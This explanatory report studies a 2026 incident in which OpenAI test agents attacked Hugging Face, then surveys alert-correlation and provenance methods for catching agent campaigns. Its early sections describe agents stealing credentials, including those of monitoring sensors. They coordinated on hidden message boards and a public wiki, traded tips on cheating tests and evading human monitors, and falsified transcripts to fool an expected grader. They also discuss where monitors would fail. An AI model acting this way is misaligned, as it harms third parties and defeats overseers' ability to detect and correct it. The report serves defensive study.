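Responders may have little time to act after an alert. At 14:43, agents stole more credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. An intruder with those sensor credentials might have been able to interfere with later alerts, though OpenAI does not report that the agents did so. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

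On July 20, responders reviewed files the agents had stored in an account on another company's platform. The files included credentials for Hugging Face, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again to have them cancelled. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in on its systems. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

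Three such matches are unlikely to be coincidental. Making them took no sophisticated analysis, but each company held only half of each pair. Hugging Face could have recognised the server name earlier if it had known what the name belonged to, while OpenAI had no reason to search its records for stolen Hugging Face credentials until it knew about the theft. A quick, routine exchange of such identifiers after July 16 might have saved several days, but it would not have prevented the break-in, which was already over.

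Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is fair for the week of the attack, when no system read the agents' reasoning and raised an alarm, but it only partly explains the earlier weeks. Tools and staff detected warning signs in May, June and early July, and on June 27 responders had correctly identified the cause. However, nobody had both the job of comparing these signs and the authority to stop the tests.

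### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products, which it had switched off for these tests or never applied to them, would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It makes a similar claim about the monitoring it introduced afterwards. The evidence for these claims varies widely between safeguards.

| Safeguard | What OpenAI tested it on | Reported result |
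|---|---|---|
| Filters that detect dangerous hacking requests | Model outputs from ExploitGym | They would have flagged the high-risk outputs |
| Production instructions and agent software | A new test of whether agents attack systems outside their task | The rate can fall below 1% of its previous level |
| Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky tool calls | Runs from the incident, number not given | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run |
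| Expanded monitoring of agents' reasoning | Not described | It would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in |

The result for the filters is plausible, but it is weak evidence about detection. Agents in ExploitGym are assigned to write working exploits, so a filter for dangerous hacking should flag the assigned work. If it also flags the attack on Hugging Face, it hasn't distinguished that unauthorised attack from the assigned work. OpenAI also deliberately turns these filters off for such tests to measure what a model can do without them. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but assessing this was outside its remit. The filters may be a serious obstacle for a customer who tries to use a public model in the same way.

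The second row is about prevention. Better instructions made agents less likely to attack systems outside their task, but this result doesn't show defenders how to detect the agents that still do. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and writes only that the rate "can" fall this far.

Auto-review comes closest to a proper test of a monitor, since OpenAI ran it on real records of the incident. Even so, the published description leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge it:

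- how many runs OpenAI tested, and how it chose them
- who decided which actions counted as dangerous
- what share of those actions "most" refers to
- how often the reviewer flags harmless work

The last omission matters most because every run that OpenAI mentions came from a known attack, so the result measures only recall. A useless reviewer that objected to every tool call would have scored even better.

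It is also unclear which actions auto-review would have examined. In OpenAI's coding product, it examines tool calls that need elevated permissions. According to METR, posting on the message board needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages. Auto-review used in the normal way might therefore have caught parts of the break-in without examining the coordination behind it. A replay also can't show what would have happened after the first dangerous action was blocked. The attack might have ended, or the agents might have tried something else, as they did when Hugging Face's checks stopped them.

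The claim about monitoring the agents' reasoning is the boldest of the four, and the only one for which OpenAI describes no test. It is plausible because the agents discussed what they were doing so openly. But detection "more than a day before" the break-in could still have come up to two days after agents had got back onto the internet on July 8. OpenAI also expanded this monitoring using lessons from the incident, and it is easier to catch an attack the designers have already studied than a new one.

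An alert would have helped only if staff had then stopped the run, and they let it continue after investigating the June 27 alert. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Previously, tests continued unless somebody made a case for stopping them. The new rule might have made more difference in June than a better detector, because the detector had already raised an alert. How much harmless activity the rule interrupts will depend on the number of false alarms, which OpenAI hasn't published.

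All these monitors also depend on an accurate trace. Agents on the board were convinced that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, and they put a lot of effort into falsifying those transcripts. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which the recorded result of a tool call was not the real one. The ones it found were small, obvious experiments, and the preparations for them were still visible in the transcripts. But OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. These statements could both be true if the monitors use a different record from the one METR received, but neither organisation says whether they do.

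METR's experience is a reason for some caution about automated reviewers. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When it wrote up the disguised pull request, for example, it didn't make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. Different instructions might help, and METR did get somewhat better results after changing its prompts. But GPT-5.6 Sol's task was to investigate a known attack, so a monitor that reads thousands of mostly harmless runs may be easier to mislead.

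### A message board on a public wiki

Besides the board in Artifactory, OpenAI's agents also used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit, for about two months in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes a report by independent researchers called the Nightingale collective, who attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. The agents exchanged tips on cheating in their tests, on hacking and on hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

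A single edit to a public wiki is ordinary, but the agents made thousands of them on a nearly abandoned site, which is unusual. The site's moderators started deleting the pages in June but couldn't stop the agents from writing more. One agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page for the others to find.

The agents did little to hide their origin. Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose such a name, so the names weren't proof, but they gave the moderators a lead on whom to ask. The Nightingale researchers also noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. They inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down.

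OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and it has not said when it first knew. The date matters because, if staff found the wiki before July, they had another example of agents setting up a shared message board at a time when the leaders of incident response hadn't recognised the importance of the first. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models had shown a general tendency to create such boards since at least May.

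Volunteers with no security tools noticed the activity on the wiki because the agents had picked a quiet site with publicly visible pages. There was far more traffic in Artifactory, but it was in a cache that people had little reason to read. Similar activity on a busy public site could be harder to notice than in either case.

### When people hide the purpose

A monitor can detect a harmful campaign more easily when the agents write down their real plans. In the espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the agents had only the operators' cover story that the work was defensive security testing. If an agent believed that story, a monitor reading its reasoning would have found an innocent explanation for each task.

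A monitor in that position can't rely on a confession. It can check the cover story, for instance by asking whether the client of a supposed security test has agreed to it, or it can look at the overall pattern of work. Anthropic's account supports looking at the pattern, since sustained activity led to detection. The July 4 outage and the crowded wiki were noticed in much the same way. All three operations were large enough to be conspicuous, so they offer little assurance that smaller ones would be detected.

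### What case reports cannot show

Every campaign described here became known because a server failed, moderators saw pages filling up, a victim linked its alerts or a provider noticed persistent use. Campaigns that went unnoticed are missing from the record, and nobody can estimate their number from the ones that were caught. The reports are therefore better evidence of how detection can fail than of how often it succeeds.

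The companies involved also have an interest in how the events are described. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general is investigating OpenAI, which also sells the products whose safeguards it says would have worked. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, and one of its main lessons for defenders is to have a model ready that they can run themselves. These interests don't make either claim wrong, and OpenAI did publish details that embarrass it, but readers can't check most of the details.

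METR's investigation is of limited help here because OpenAI set the dates and kept the right to remove non-public information from the text, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that concern for its working relationships with AI companies influenced some judgement calls. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that such groups depend on the companies for access and have reason to stay on good terms with them.

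METR was not asked to assess how OpenAI handled the warnings, and nearly all the transcripts it read date from July 7 or later. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the sighting in May, the decision on June 27 and the reasoning behind the repairs of July 5 and 6.

Published timelines, even fully candid ones, include the alerts that turned out to matter and leave out the others handled in those weeks, which makes the staff's decisions hard to judge in hindsight. If the June 27 alert was one of three that month, letting the tests continue was a serious mistake. If it was one of three hundred, most of them caused by agents doing what a hacking test requires, the decision is easier to understand, and a rule of stopping for every such alert would have halted the testing.

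## Recording events and linking them into one case

Investigators connected the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's agents through a few identifiers that appeared in both companies' records, including a storage account and a server name. An analyst needs a shared value like these to link any two events. If nobody logged the value, later analysis usually can't recover it, so a defender has to decide in advance what to log each time an agent acts.

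### What each record needs

If an agent compresses a patent application, deletes the original, and later deletes the archive in a clean-up, a log of tool names would contain only three entries: compress, delete, delete. Recording the arguments of each call helps, but the last command may have been to delete every file ending in ".zip", which doesn't name the archive. The analyst also needs the list of files that the command actually removed to see that the clean-up destroyed the last copy.

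| Field | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| Start and end time | Put events in order and rule out causes that came after their supposed effects |
| Agent and run | Tell apart agents that use the same login |
| Session | Collect the calls from one conversation |
| Account | Collect the sessions of one customer |
| Credential | Follow one key across accounts and machines |
| Arguments | Find the file, address or record that a call concerned |
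| Result | Find out what the call returned or changed, or that it failed |
| Source of the data used | Trace a value back to the page, file or earlier result it came from |

An account name alone does not always identify the agent behind an action. Many of OpenAI's agents, for example, shared a login. The log can record a fingerprint of each key, a short code computed from it, instead of the key itself, so that anyone who steals the log does not get working keys. The log should also include failed calls, so that an analyst can see when security checks repeatedly block an agent.

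Defenders can collect these fields at three levels, and each has a gap that another can fill. At the model level, the trace contains the user's request, the agent's written reasoning and the calls it asked for. It is the best evidence of purpose, but agents can falsify it, as some of OpenAI's did. A tool or service can keep its own log of the requests it received and the answers it sent. An agent can't change this log as easily, but it rarely includes the reason for a request. The operating system records which programs start other programs, open files or make connections. These records cover side effects that never appear in the trace, such as when a script run by the agent contacts a website on its own.

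The three records are much more useful when they share an identifier. If the trace, the tool's log and the new process all carry the same call number, an analyst can compare the result in the trace with the one the tool sent. Without that number, the analyst has to match entries by time and content, which gets difficult when hundreds of agents run similar commands in the same minute.

### Grouping alerts that look alike

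Once events are recorded, they have to be linked. *MAAC* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2020) divides alert correlation methods into five families, based on similar attributes, logical connections between attack steps, statistics, network structure, and provenance.

The simplest approach is to group alerts with similar attributes, such as target address, time and type of suspected attack. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an intruder who controls one machine scans five others for a weakness. Two detection products each raise five alerts about the scan, but they describe the scanning tool in different words. A program that compared the exact text would treat these as two separate problems.

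MAAC converts each alert's description into a list of numbers using Doc2vec, a method that gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers. It merges consecutive alerts that concern the same hosts and have similar enough descriptions, and keeps a count of the duplicates. In tests on three datasets, MAAC reduced the number of alerts by more than 90%.

This approach needs no library of known attacks, but someone has to choose the attributes, the time window and how similar events must be to match. It works best on repeated events and worst on a campaign's sequence of different steps. A port scan and a theft of files, for example, don't resemble each other and may not involve the same machine. With agents, it would readily group 50 similar file reads but could easily leave out the one upload that made them matter.

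### Matching what one step provides with what the next requires

An intruder usually takes one step because it makes another possible. In 2002, Peng Ning and two colleagues at North Carolina State University published a method for finding this relationship. *A Toolkit for Intrusion Alerts Correlation based on Prerequisites and Consequences*, a thesis on the same method, defines an alert's prerequisite as what must be true for the suspected attack to succeed, and its consequence as what may be true if it does.

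The method links alert h₁ to a later alert h₂ if

some condition c in the consequences of h₁ equals some condition p in the prerequisites of h₂, and c ends before p begins.

The consequences include anything they imply under stated rules. For example, access to a machine implies that the machine is compromised.

*Building Attack Scenarios through Integration of Complementary Alert Correlation Methods*, a follow-up paper by Ning, Xu and colleagues, gives an example in which an intruder finds a vulnerable machine, breaks in and installs software for flooding other sites with traffic. The table puts the paper's definitions into words, with V for the victim and W for a second machine.

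| Alert | Prerequisite | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ping | None | V exists |
| Port scan | V exists | V runs a service on a certain port |
| Exploit against a file-transfer service | V runs that service, and the service has a certain flaw | The intruder has access to V |
| Remote shell between V and W | The intruder has access to V and W | V and W are compromised |
| Flooding software | V and W are compromised | V and W are ready to attack other sites |

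The raw alerts arrive as five separate entries, probably with thousands of others in between. The ping may establish that V exists, which is the prerequisite of the port scan, so the method links the two. The scan may reveal a service on V that the exploit requires, so the method links those as well. No alert reports that the service has the necessary flaw, but the method requires only one matching condition. The exploit may give the intruder access to V, which is half of what the remote shell requires, and the remote shell leaves both machines in the state that the flooding software requires. These links join all five alerts into one chain. There is also a direct link from the exploit to the flooding software, because access to V implies that V is compromised.

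Now suppose the sensor misses the exploit. The scan still establishes that V runs a service, but the remote shell requires access to V, and no remaining alert shows that the attacker gained it. The chain splits in two, and each piece looks less serious than the whole. One is a scan, which any machine on the internet receives constantly, and the other starts with a remote shell session, which might be an administrator at work.

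The thesis conjectures that alerts linked to others are more likely to be true than isolated ones. That is reasonable, but a security team that discarded isolated alerts could lose real evidence whenever a sensor missed the step connecting them to other alerts.

### Guessing the missing step

Ning, Xu and colleagues' paper is mainly about repairing such breaks. Their system first uses similarity to find pieces that might belong together, such as two that each contain an alert with the same target address. It then searches a graph of all known attack types for any that could connect the pieces. In the example, an exploit against either the file-transfer service or a mail service could connect them. Either way, the scanned machine has to be at one end of the remote shell session, so the system can reject pairs of alerts whose addresses don't fit. Finally, an analyst checks recorded network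 traffic, which rules out an attack on V's mail service if V received no mail traffic in the relevant period.

The researchers tested the idea on a staged attack from 2000 that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had commissioned for this kind of work. They deleted every alert for the exploit that gave the intruder access, which split the attack into several pieces, some of them single alerts. In traffic from inside the network, the system correctly restored three missing exploits, but it also added a web exploit and a file upload that had not happened, along with several remote shell steps that it could not match to real alerts. In traffic from the network's outer segment, it correctly restored three exploits and added one that had not happened.

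This was a fairly easy test, because the deleted exploit was still in the library of known attacks. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if every step of an attack is unknown, and they call their evaluation preliminary. The library also takes a lot of work to build and maintain. Alhaj, Siraj and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Attack Scenario Construction Model based on Attack Steps and Stages Identification*, point out that nobody can write down every rule, and that a condition being met doesn't prove that an earlier attack met it. For example, access to V doesn't prove that an attack came first, because an administrator has access too.

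That objection is more serious for AI agents. Reading a file is a prerequisite for emailing its contents, so a rule of this kind would connect nearly every read to every later email. The links would be correct but just as common in honest work. Such loose rules work in network security because the method's inputs are alerts, which a detector has already flagged as suspicious. A campaign of harmless-looking tool calls may produce no alerts. A defender then has to collect much weaker signals than an analyst would normally want, or work from the raw events.

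### BotHunter and the value of weak warnings

*BotHunter* (Gu, Porras and colleagues, 2007) took the first of these options. The system monitors traffic between an organisation's network and the internet for signs that malware has turned a computer into a "bot", which an intruder controls remotely. It looks for five events: a scan from outside, an exploit from outside, a program download, contact with a command server, and scans of other machines by the computer itself.

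BotHunter keeps a table with a row for each internal computer and enters each warning under the event it suggests. Nobody is supposed to read the individual warnings. The system reports an infection if it finds at least two different outward signs (the download, the command traffic and the scanning), or just one of them along with an exploit from outside. The events don't have to occur in a strict order, and the system removes warnings after a set time.

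BotHunter can therefore work without an exploit alert, whose absence broke the chain in the earlier example. In February 2007 it reported a computer at Georgia Tech that had been scanned, joined a chat channel and started scanning other computers. No sensor had detected the exploit, but the chat server's address was on two lists of known command servers.

The main test used Windows machines that the researchers had deliberately left vulnerable to attack. Over three weeks, BotHunter detected 1,920 of 2,019 successful infections, a recall of 95.1%. Corrupted data caused 86% of the misses, and the researchers suspected a fault in how their system rotated its log files. The high recall applies to a narrow range of attacks, because every infection arrived through the same two network ports and the warnings formed only about 40 distinct patterns.

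The researchers also ran BotHunter for four months on the network of Georgia Tech's College of Computing. Its sensors produced about 2.56 million warnings, more than 20,000 a day, which the system reduced to 98 reports, or about one for every 26,000 warnings. Sixty of the reports came from access to mail servers. The researchers could not investigate the others properly because they had no full recordings of the traffic, so they counted all 98 as false alarms. The test is good evidence that an analyst would have little to read, but it doesn't show that the reports were usually right.

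A linking method's results depend heavily on the length of its time window. In laboratory tests, one slow bot's infection outlasted BotHunter's four-minute window, and the system produced two partial reports. With a ten-minute window, it produced one report. Linking the events of a campaign that an agent carries out over days would require a far longer window, which would also collect far more unrelated warnings.

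The sample report in the BotHunter paper gives some entries in Pacific time and others in Eastern time. Taken literally, the timestamps put the malware download about an hour before the exploit that caused it. This may only be a mistake in preparing the figure. BotHunter's loose ordering would still let it link the two events, but Ning's rule would not, because it requires a consequence to end before the matching prerequisite begins.

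### Learning connections from statistics

A defender with no library of attacks can look for types of alert that tend to occur together. Wang and colleagues cite work by Qin that uses the Granger causality test. In outline, an analyst counts alerts of types A and B in each interval and checks whether past counts of A and B together predict B better than past counts of B alone. If they do, A may lead to B.

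Such methods can find connections that no expert thought of, but they need repetition to establish a pattern, and a campaign that happens once provides very little. Events can also be statistically linked for ordinary reasons, such as a backup and a virus scan that both start at two in the morning. Computing is another problem, because many learning-based methods compare alerts in pairs, as Alhaj and colleagues note. BotHunter produced about 20,000 warnings a day on campus, which would make almost 200 million pairs.

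DeepCASE, a more recent system, learns which earlier events give an alert its context, then groups alerts with similar contexts so that an analyst can judge each group at once. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* that it reduced analysts' workload by about 90% in an evaluation that included real company data. They add that it has difficulty starting without a history of past events, and that an attacker could in theory inject events to mislead it.

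### Following the possible paths through a network

An attack graph maps the routes an intruder could take through a particular network by exploiting one weakness after another. If a web server has a known flaw and can connect to a database, the graph includes a path from the internet through the server to the database. An alert on the server followed by one on the database could then be steps in the same attack. If the two machines can't reach each other, the alerts are probably unrelated.

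A defender needs an accurate inventory of machines, connections and flaws to draw the map. The map misses undiscovered flaws and becomes outdated when the network changes. The number of paths also rises very quickly as the network grows.

Agiollo, Lazzeretti and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 73 papers that combine attack graphs with intrusion detection. In 46 of them, researchers build the graph from alerts. This reduces the need for a complete map, but a step that raises no alert may be missing from the graph. In other papers, researchers use an existing graph to filter out false alarms or improve the detector. Most of the papers assume that the graph and detector are combined once and that the combination then stays fixed, but networks and threats keep changing. Agiollo and colleagues propose a continuous cycle in which alerts update the graph and the graph improves detection, and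 they built a proof of concept.

Attack graphs suit agents that break into machines better than agents that misuse access they already have. The patent example involved no software flaw. The user was presumably allowed to compress and delete files, so a graph of exploitable weaknesses would have included neither action.

### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph starts from the operating system's raw records, so it can include steps that set off no alert. Each program, file and network connection becomes a point in the graph, and an arrow shows that one affected another. If a browser saves a file, and a script reads it and then opens a connection, the graph contains a path from the browser to the connection. An analyst alerted to the connection can follow the arrows backwards to find where the activity began, then forwards to find what else it affected.

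This approach needs detailed logging on every machine before the attack starts. It doesn't need a description of the attack, but someone still has to decide which paths are suspicious. *NoDoze* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) does this by measuring how unusual the history behind an alert is. For every alert, it builds a graph of the events that led to the alert and the events that followed. It scores each event by how often similar events have happened before in the organisation, then spreads the scores along the graph's arrows to produce a total for the whole history.

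A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose a detector raises the same alert on two computers because a script on each contacted an outside server. On the first computer, the nightly backup program started the script, which it does on 90% of nights, and the script contacts that server 80% of the time. The combined frequency is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. On the second, a word processor started the script, which happens in 1% of cases, and the script contacted a server that such scripts use 5% of the time. The combined frequency is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The history on the second computer is over a thousand times rarer, so an analyst should look at that computer first.

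In an evaluation on 364 alerts, *NoDoze* reduced false alarms by 86%, which the researchers say saved analysts more than 90 hours. For the real attacks, its graphs were about a hundredth the size of those from conventional tools and still contained the information an investigator needed. The results are impressive, but 364 alerts is a small number for a large company.

Ranking by rarity may work less well against the campaigns at issue here, because the whole history may score as ordinary if each step often follows the one before it in normal work. The method would be better at catching an agent that reads a payroll file for the first time than at catching one that reads it every Friday and one Friday sends it to the wrong person.

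### Dependency explosion

A browser that runs all day might receive data from 500 sites and then save 200 files. The operating system records each event, but it normally doesn't record which site supplied the contents of which file. To be sure of including the real connections, the graph has to link every file to every site, which makes 100,000 possible connections. Other long-running programs then open some of the files and multiply the connections again. An analyst who traces the connections back from one alert may end up with most of the day's activity on the machine.

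Researchers call this *dependency explosion*, and Ndichu and colleagues describe it as the central challenge in provenance analysis. NoDoze deals with it by keeping only the unusual parts of the graph. DEPCOMM, another system in their survey, summarises groups of related processes and makes graphs 97.5% smaller. Ndichu and colleagues warn that the summary can obscure rare attack paths. Every such method must discard connections before anyone knows for certain which ones belong to the attack.

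The calculations also take time. Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) write in *Carbon Filter* that provenance-based methods can take over a minute to inspect an alert, while customers of security products may face tens of millions of alerts a day. At one minute each, 10 million alerts would keep almost 7,000 processors busy around the clock. Several of these researchers work for Broadcom, which sells such products, so they know the volumes but also have an interest in a faster alternative. A defender could run a fast filter first and use the graph only for the alerts that remain, but the filter might remove alerts that only the graph would show to be important.

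Research since NoDoze has produced many technically sophisticated systems but much less evidence from daily use. Ndichu and colleagues found 87 core studies of alert screening, 30 of them on correlation. They examined 11 representative correlation systems in detail and classed the evidence for all 11 as coming from public benchmarks or simulations, with none from a controlled trial in a working security team. Nine relied mainly on one family of datasets released by DARPA in 2018, which consists of system logs from staged attacks.

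Several of the newer systems use neural networks that learn from graphs, and they often score close to perfect on benchmarks. The survey's conclusion is more cautious because only a minority of papers report the delay, memory use or time saved under realistic loads, and the DARPA data is weighted towards Linux provenance graphs over records from Windows security products, online business software and cloud services. These less represented records probably matter most for agents, since much of an agent's work consists of calls to online services.

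### Graphs of an agent's own work

An agent is an extreme case of a long-running program with many inputs, because any earlier tool result in its conversation could have influenced the next call. For a trace with 100 calls, a graph of every possible influence of one call on a later one would have 4,950 arrows. Only a few connections between calls matter in the patent example.

The operating system's records are too coarse to help much, because they may show a single agent program reading and writing all day. The trace is more useful because it contains the arguments of each call and the text of each result. If an account number appears in a database result and later in an outgoing message, the two calls are probably connected. But matching text this way fails when the model summarises the data, translates it or acts on it without repeating it.

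The scheduling agent in *Local Allow, Global Deny* is an example of that last problem, since its choice of slot depended on a confidential calendar entry but copied no text from it. A graph of copied data would have no arrow from the entry to the slot. Including every possible influence would add that arrow, but the graph would have the same arrow if the entry were an ordinary meeting.

A defender who knows the forbidden route in advance can write a data-flow rule against it, such as ToolGuardian's rule against sending records from a database query into a GitHub project. The defender has to name the source and the destination, and the system has to recognise the records when they arrive. Someone looking for an unfamiliar campaign knows neither the source nor the destination. ChainWatch is designed to judge sequences of agent events more generally, but it has no measured detection rate.

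The measured results for alert correlation and provenance in this area all come from conventional networks and operating systems, including those for Ning's experiments, BotHunter, NoDoze and the 11 systems that Ndichu and colleagues examined. None of them show how often a graph of agents' tool calls would reveal a campaign, or how many harmless tasks it would flag. The success rates can't be assumed to apply to agents, because malware has to do some things that legitimate programs seldom do, while an agent may do harm using only routine calls.

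The level of detail in the log matters even more when several agents work together. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board in OpenAI's package store in July 2026. If a graph represents the board as a single node, every agent that wrote to it could have influenced every agent that read it. That gives about 1.4 million ordered pairs, from which an investigator learns almost nothing about who did what. If the log instead identifies each message and which agents wrote and read it, the investigator can start from the message containing stolen Hugging Face credentials and list the agents that opened it.

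## Recognising an attack by its stages

Linking related events gives an analyst cases to judge, but most of those cases will be harmless. A software update downloads a program, runs it, changes system files and deletes the installer, and a good log connects all of these steps. To tell an update from a break-in, some detectors check whether the linked events look like successive stages of an attack.

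### The kill chain and ATT&CK

The best-known list of stages comes from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, borrowed the term "kill chain" from military targeting and divided an intrusion into seven phases:

| Phase | What the intruder does |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses targets and researches them, for example by collecting email addresses |
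| Weaponization | Combines malware and an exploit in a file that the victim might open |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the victim by email, website or USB stick |
| Exploitation | Gets the code to run, through a software flaw or by tricking the user |
| Installation | Installs a backdoor to keep access |
| Command and control (C2) | Connects the backdoor to a server and starts giving orders |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines |

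In this model, an intruder has to complete every phase, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attack. A defender who detects a late phase can also assume that the earlier ones succeeded. If a machine is contacting a C2 server, somebody delivered malware to it and the malware ran, so analysts should work out how it arrived and close that route.

In an example from Hutchins and colleagues, Lockheed Martin's staff caught an email with a malicious PDF in March 2009, then another from the same sender the next day. Almost three weeks later, an email on a different subject arrived from a different sender, with a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown even to Microsoft. The company recognised and blocked it because it came through the same network address as the second email and carried the same backdoor as both earlier ones. A defender looking only for known exploits would have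 missed it. Attackers reuse addresses and backdoors because replacing them takes time and money. Such reuse may become a less reliable clue as language models make new malware easier to write.

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue is more detailed than the kill chain and less strict about order. It calls an intruder's immediate goal a tactic and a way of achieving it a technique. MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) list 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks. The kill chain puts everything an intruder does after gaining control into a single last phase, while ATT&CK has separate tactics for exploring the network, moving to other machines and sending data out. The tactics run roughly from first access to final damage, but an intruder may skip some and repeat others. Some techniques appear under several tactics.

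### Why weak signs count for more together

A match with one ATT&CK technique is usually poor evidence of an attack. In *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems*, Hassan, Bates and Marino (2020) found that six of the ten techniques most common among 93 hacking groups also occur often in normal computer use. ATT&CK lists file deletion, for example, because intruders delete files to cover their tracks, but ordinary users also delete files.

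Stage-based detectors treat a weak sign of an attack as stronger evidence when signs of other stages have the same cause. Suppose one program opens a command shell, another lists the computer's network connections, and a third sends a file to an outside address. An administrator might do any of these things. But if all three programs trace back to an attachment somebody opened an hour ago, an innocent explanation is much less likely.

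BotHunter used a simple version of this idea by waiting for different kinds of warning about the same computer. But a busy computer does many unrelated things, so newer systems use provenance graphs to check whether one event led to another.

### How HOLMES calculates a score

*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that turns operating-system records into alarms. It uses a seven-stage model similar to Lockheed Martin's: initial compromise, foothold, privilege escalation, internal reconnaissance, lateral movement (spreading to other machines), mission completion and cleanup.

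HOLMES builds a provenance graph from the records, then applies 16 rules, each of which assigns a stage and a severity to a kind of event. A program that reads data from an internet address outside a trusted list, for example, matches a low-severity rule for initial compromise. Opening a shell is a medium-severity sign of a foothold, but only if the graph connects the shell to an earlier sign of initial compromise. Nearly all the rules for later stages have this condition, which stops HOLMES from treating every shell on the machine as suspicious.

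In one test attack, the intruder sends malicious data to a web server and takes control of it without saving a file to disk. The server then contacts the intruder's machine, gains administrator rights, runs commands that identify the computer and its user, reads password files, sends out what it has collected and deletes a temporary file. Everything happens inside a legitimate program or programs it starts, so checking which program made the connection would not have helped. HOLMES finds signs of six of the seven stages and links them to the web server.

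The graph also contains misleading links. If an administrator opens the web server's error log in another program, data passes from the server to that program without the intruder's involvement. HOLMES therefore counts how many separate programs an intruder would have to take over to control the whole path. The count is one if the path includes only the server and programs it starts, and two if it also includes the administrator's program. HOLMES rejects a link when the count is above a limit. The tests used a limit of three, so HOLMES would have kept the link to the administrator's program.

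HOLMES is also trained on harmless activity, and it ignores any match that occurred in training unless the program now moves more data than it did then. A web server normally reads the password file once, when it starts, so a second read would count as a possible sign of an attack.

Finally, HOLMES combines the signs into a score:

score = S₁^w₁ × S₂^w₂ × … × S₇^w₇

Sᵢ is the highest severity found for stage i: 2 for low, 6 for medium, 8 for high and 10 for critical. If HOLMES finds no sign of a stage, Sᵢ is 1, which leaves the product unchanged. The weight wᵢ is (10 + i)/10, so it rises from 1.1 for the first stage to 1.7 for the last. HOLMES raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

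The table compares a single low-severity sign with one of the test attacks, in which a user downloaded and ran a malicious program.

| Stage | Weight | One-stage case | Four-stage case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial compromise | 1.1 | 2^1.1 = 2.14 | 10^1.1 = 12.59 |
| Foothold | 1.2 | 1 | 6^1.2 = 8.59 |
| Privilege escalation | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Internal reconnaissance | 1.4 | 1 | 8^1.4 = 18.38 |
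| Lateral movement | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Completing the mission | 1.6 | 1 | 8^1.6 = 27.86 |
| Cleaning up | 1.7 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **2.1** | **55,342** |

The attack scores about 26,000 times as much as the single sign. If HOLMES added the severities instead, the totals would be 32 and 2, only 16 times as much. Milajerdi and colleagues tried several kinds of sum on training data and found that the weighted product best separated attacks from harmless activity. The weighted product also prevents any single event from causing an alarm, because even a critical sign at the last stage would score only about 50, and the threshold in the live trial was 1,378.

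The formula is less suited to a campaign in which every step looks harmless. Seven low-severity signs, one for each stage, would score about 891, still below that threshold. HOLMES's own rules prevent this by giving higher severities to most later stages. But a defender who adapted the formula to agents and rated every routine tool call as "low" could miss a complete attack.

### What HOLMES detected

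The main test used nine attacks that a professional team staged for DARPA on seven computers running Windows, Linux or FreeBSD. The logs covered 20 days in total, and the attacks made up less than 0.001% of the data. The lowest-scoring attack scored 608, and the highest-scoring harmless activity scored 338, so any threshold between the two would have caught every attack without a false alarm. But Milajerdi and colleagues could see these scores before they chose the threshold, which makes the result weak evidence of how accurate the threshold would be on new data.

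The test also showed that HOLMES can detect an attack when the logs are incomplete. In the four-stage case above, the connection to the C2 server and the final clean-up were missing from the logs, but the remaining signs were more than enough. Ning's method, by contrast, could split an attack in two when a sensor missed one step. HOLMES still needs some sign of the initial compromise, since most of its other rules depend on one.

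The researchers then ran HOLMES live for two weeks, this time setting the threshold in advance and not knowing what attacks to expect. They report no missed attacks and some false alarms, but they don't give a precision figure for the trial. In another two weeks of harmless activity, HOLMES raised no alarms. The live threshold was higher than the weakest attack's score of 608 in the first test, so HOLMES would have missed a repeat of that attack. Missing it might be acceptable, because the attack was incomplete and did no damage, although a defender would prefer to catch an intruder before any damage is done.

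### RapSheet and the order of alerts

HOLMES gives the same score whatever order the signs appear in. Hassan and colleagues thought the order was useful evidence, so they built RapSheet to use it. RapSheet analyses alerts from a commercial Symantec product that records activity on each computer and compares it with rules for ATT&CK techniques. The researchers collected a week of data from 34 computers that a product development team used regularly, while security experts staged attacks on three of the computers. Symantec's product raised 58,096 alerts, but only 1,104 came from the attacks, a precision of 1.9%.

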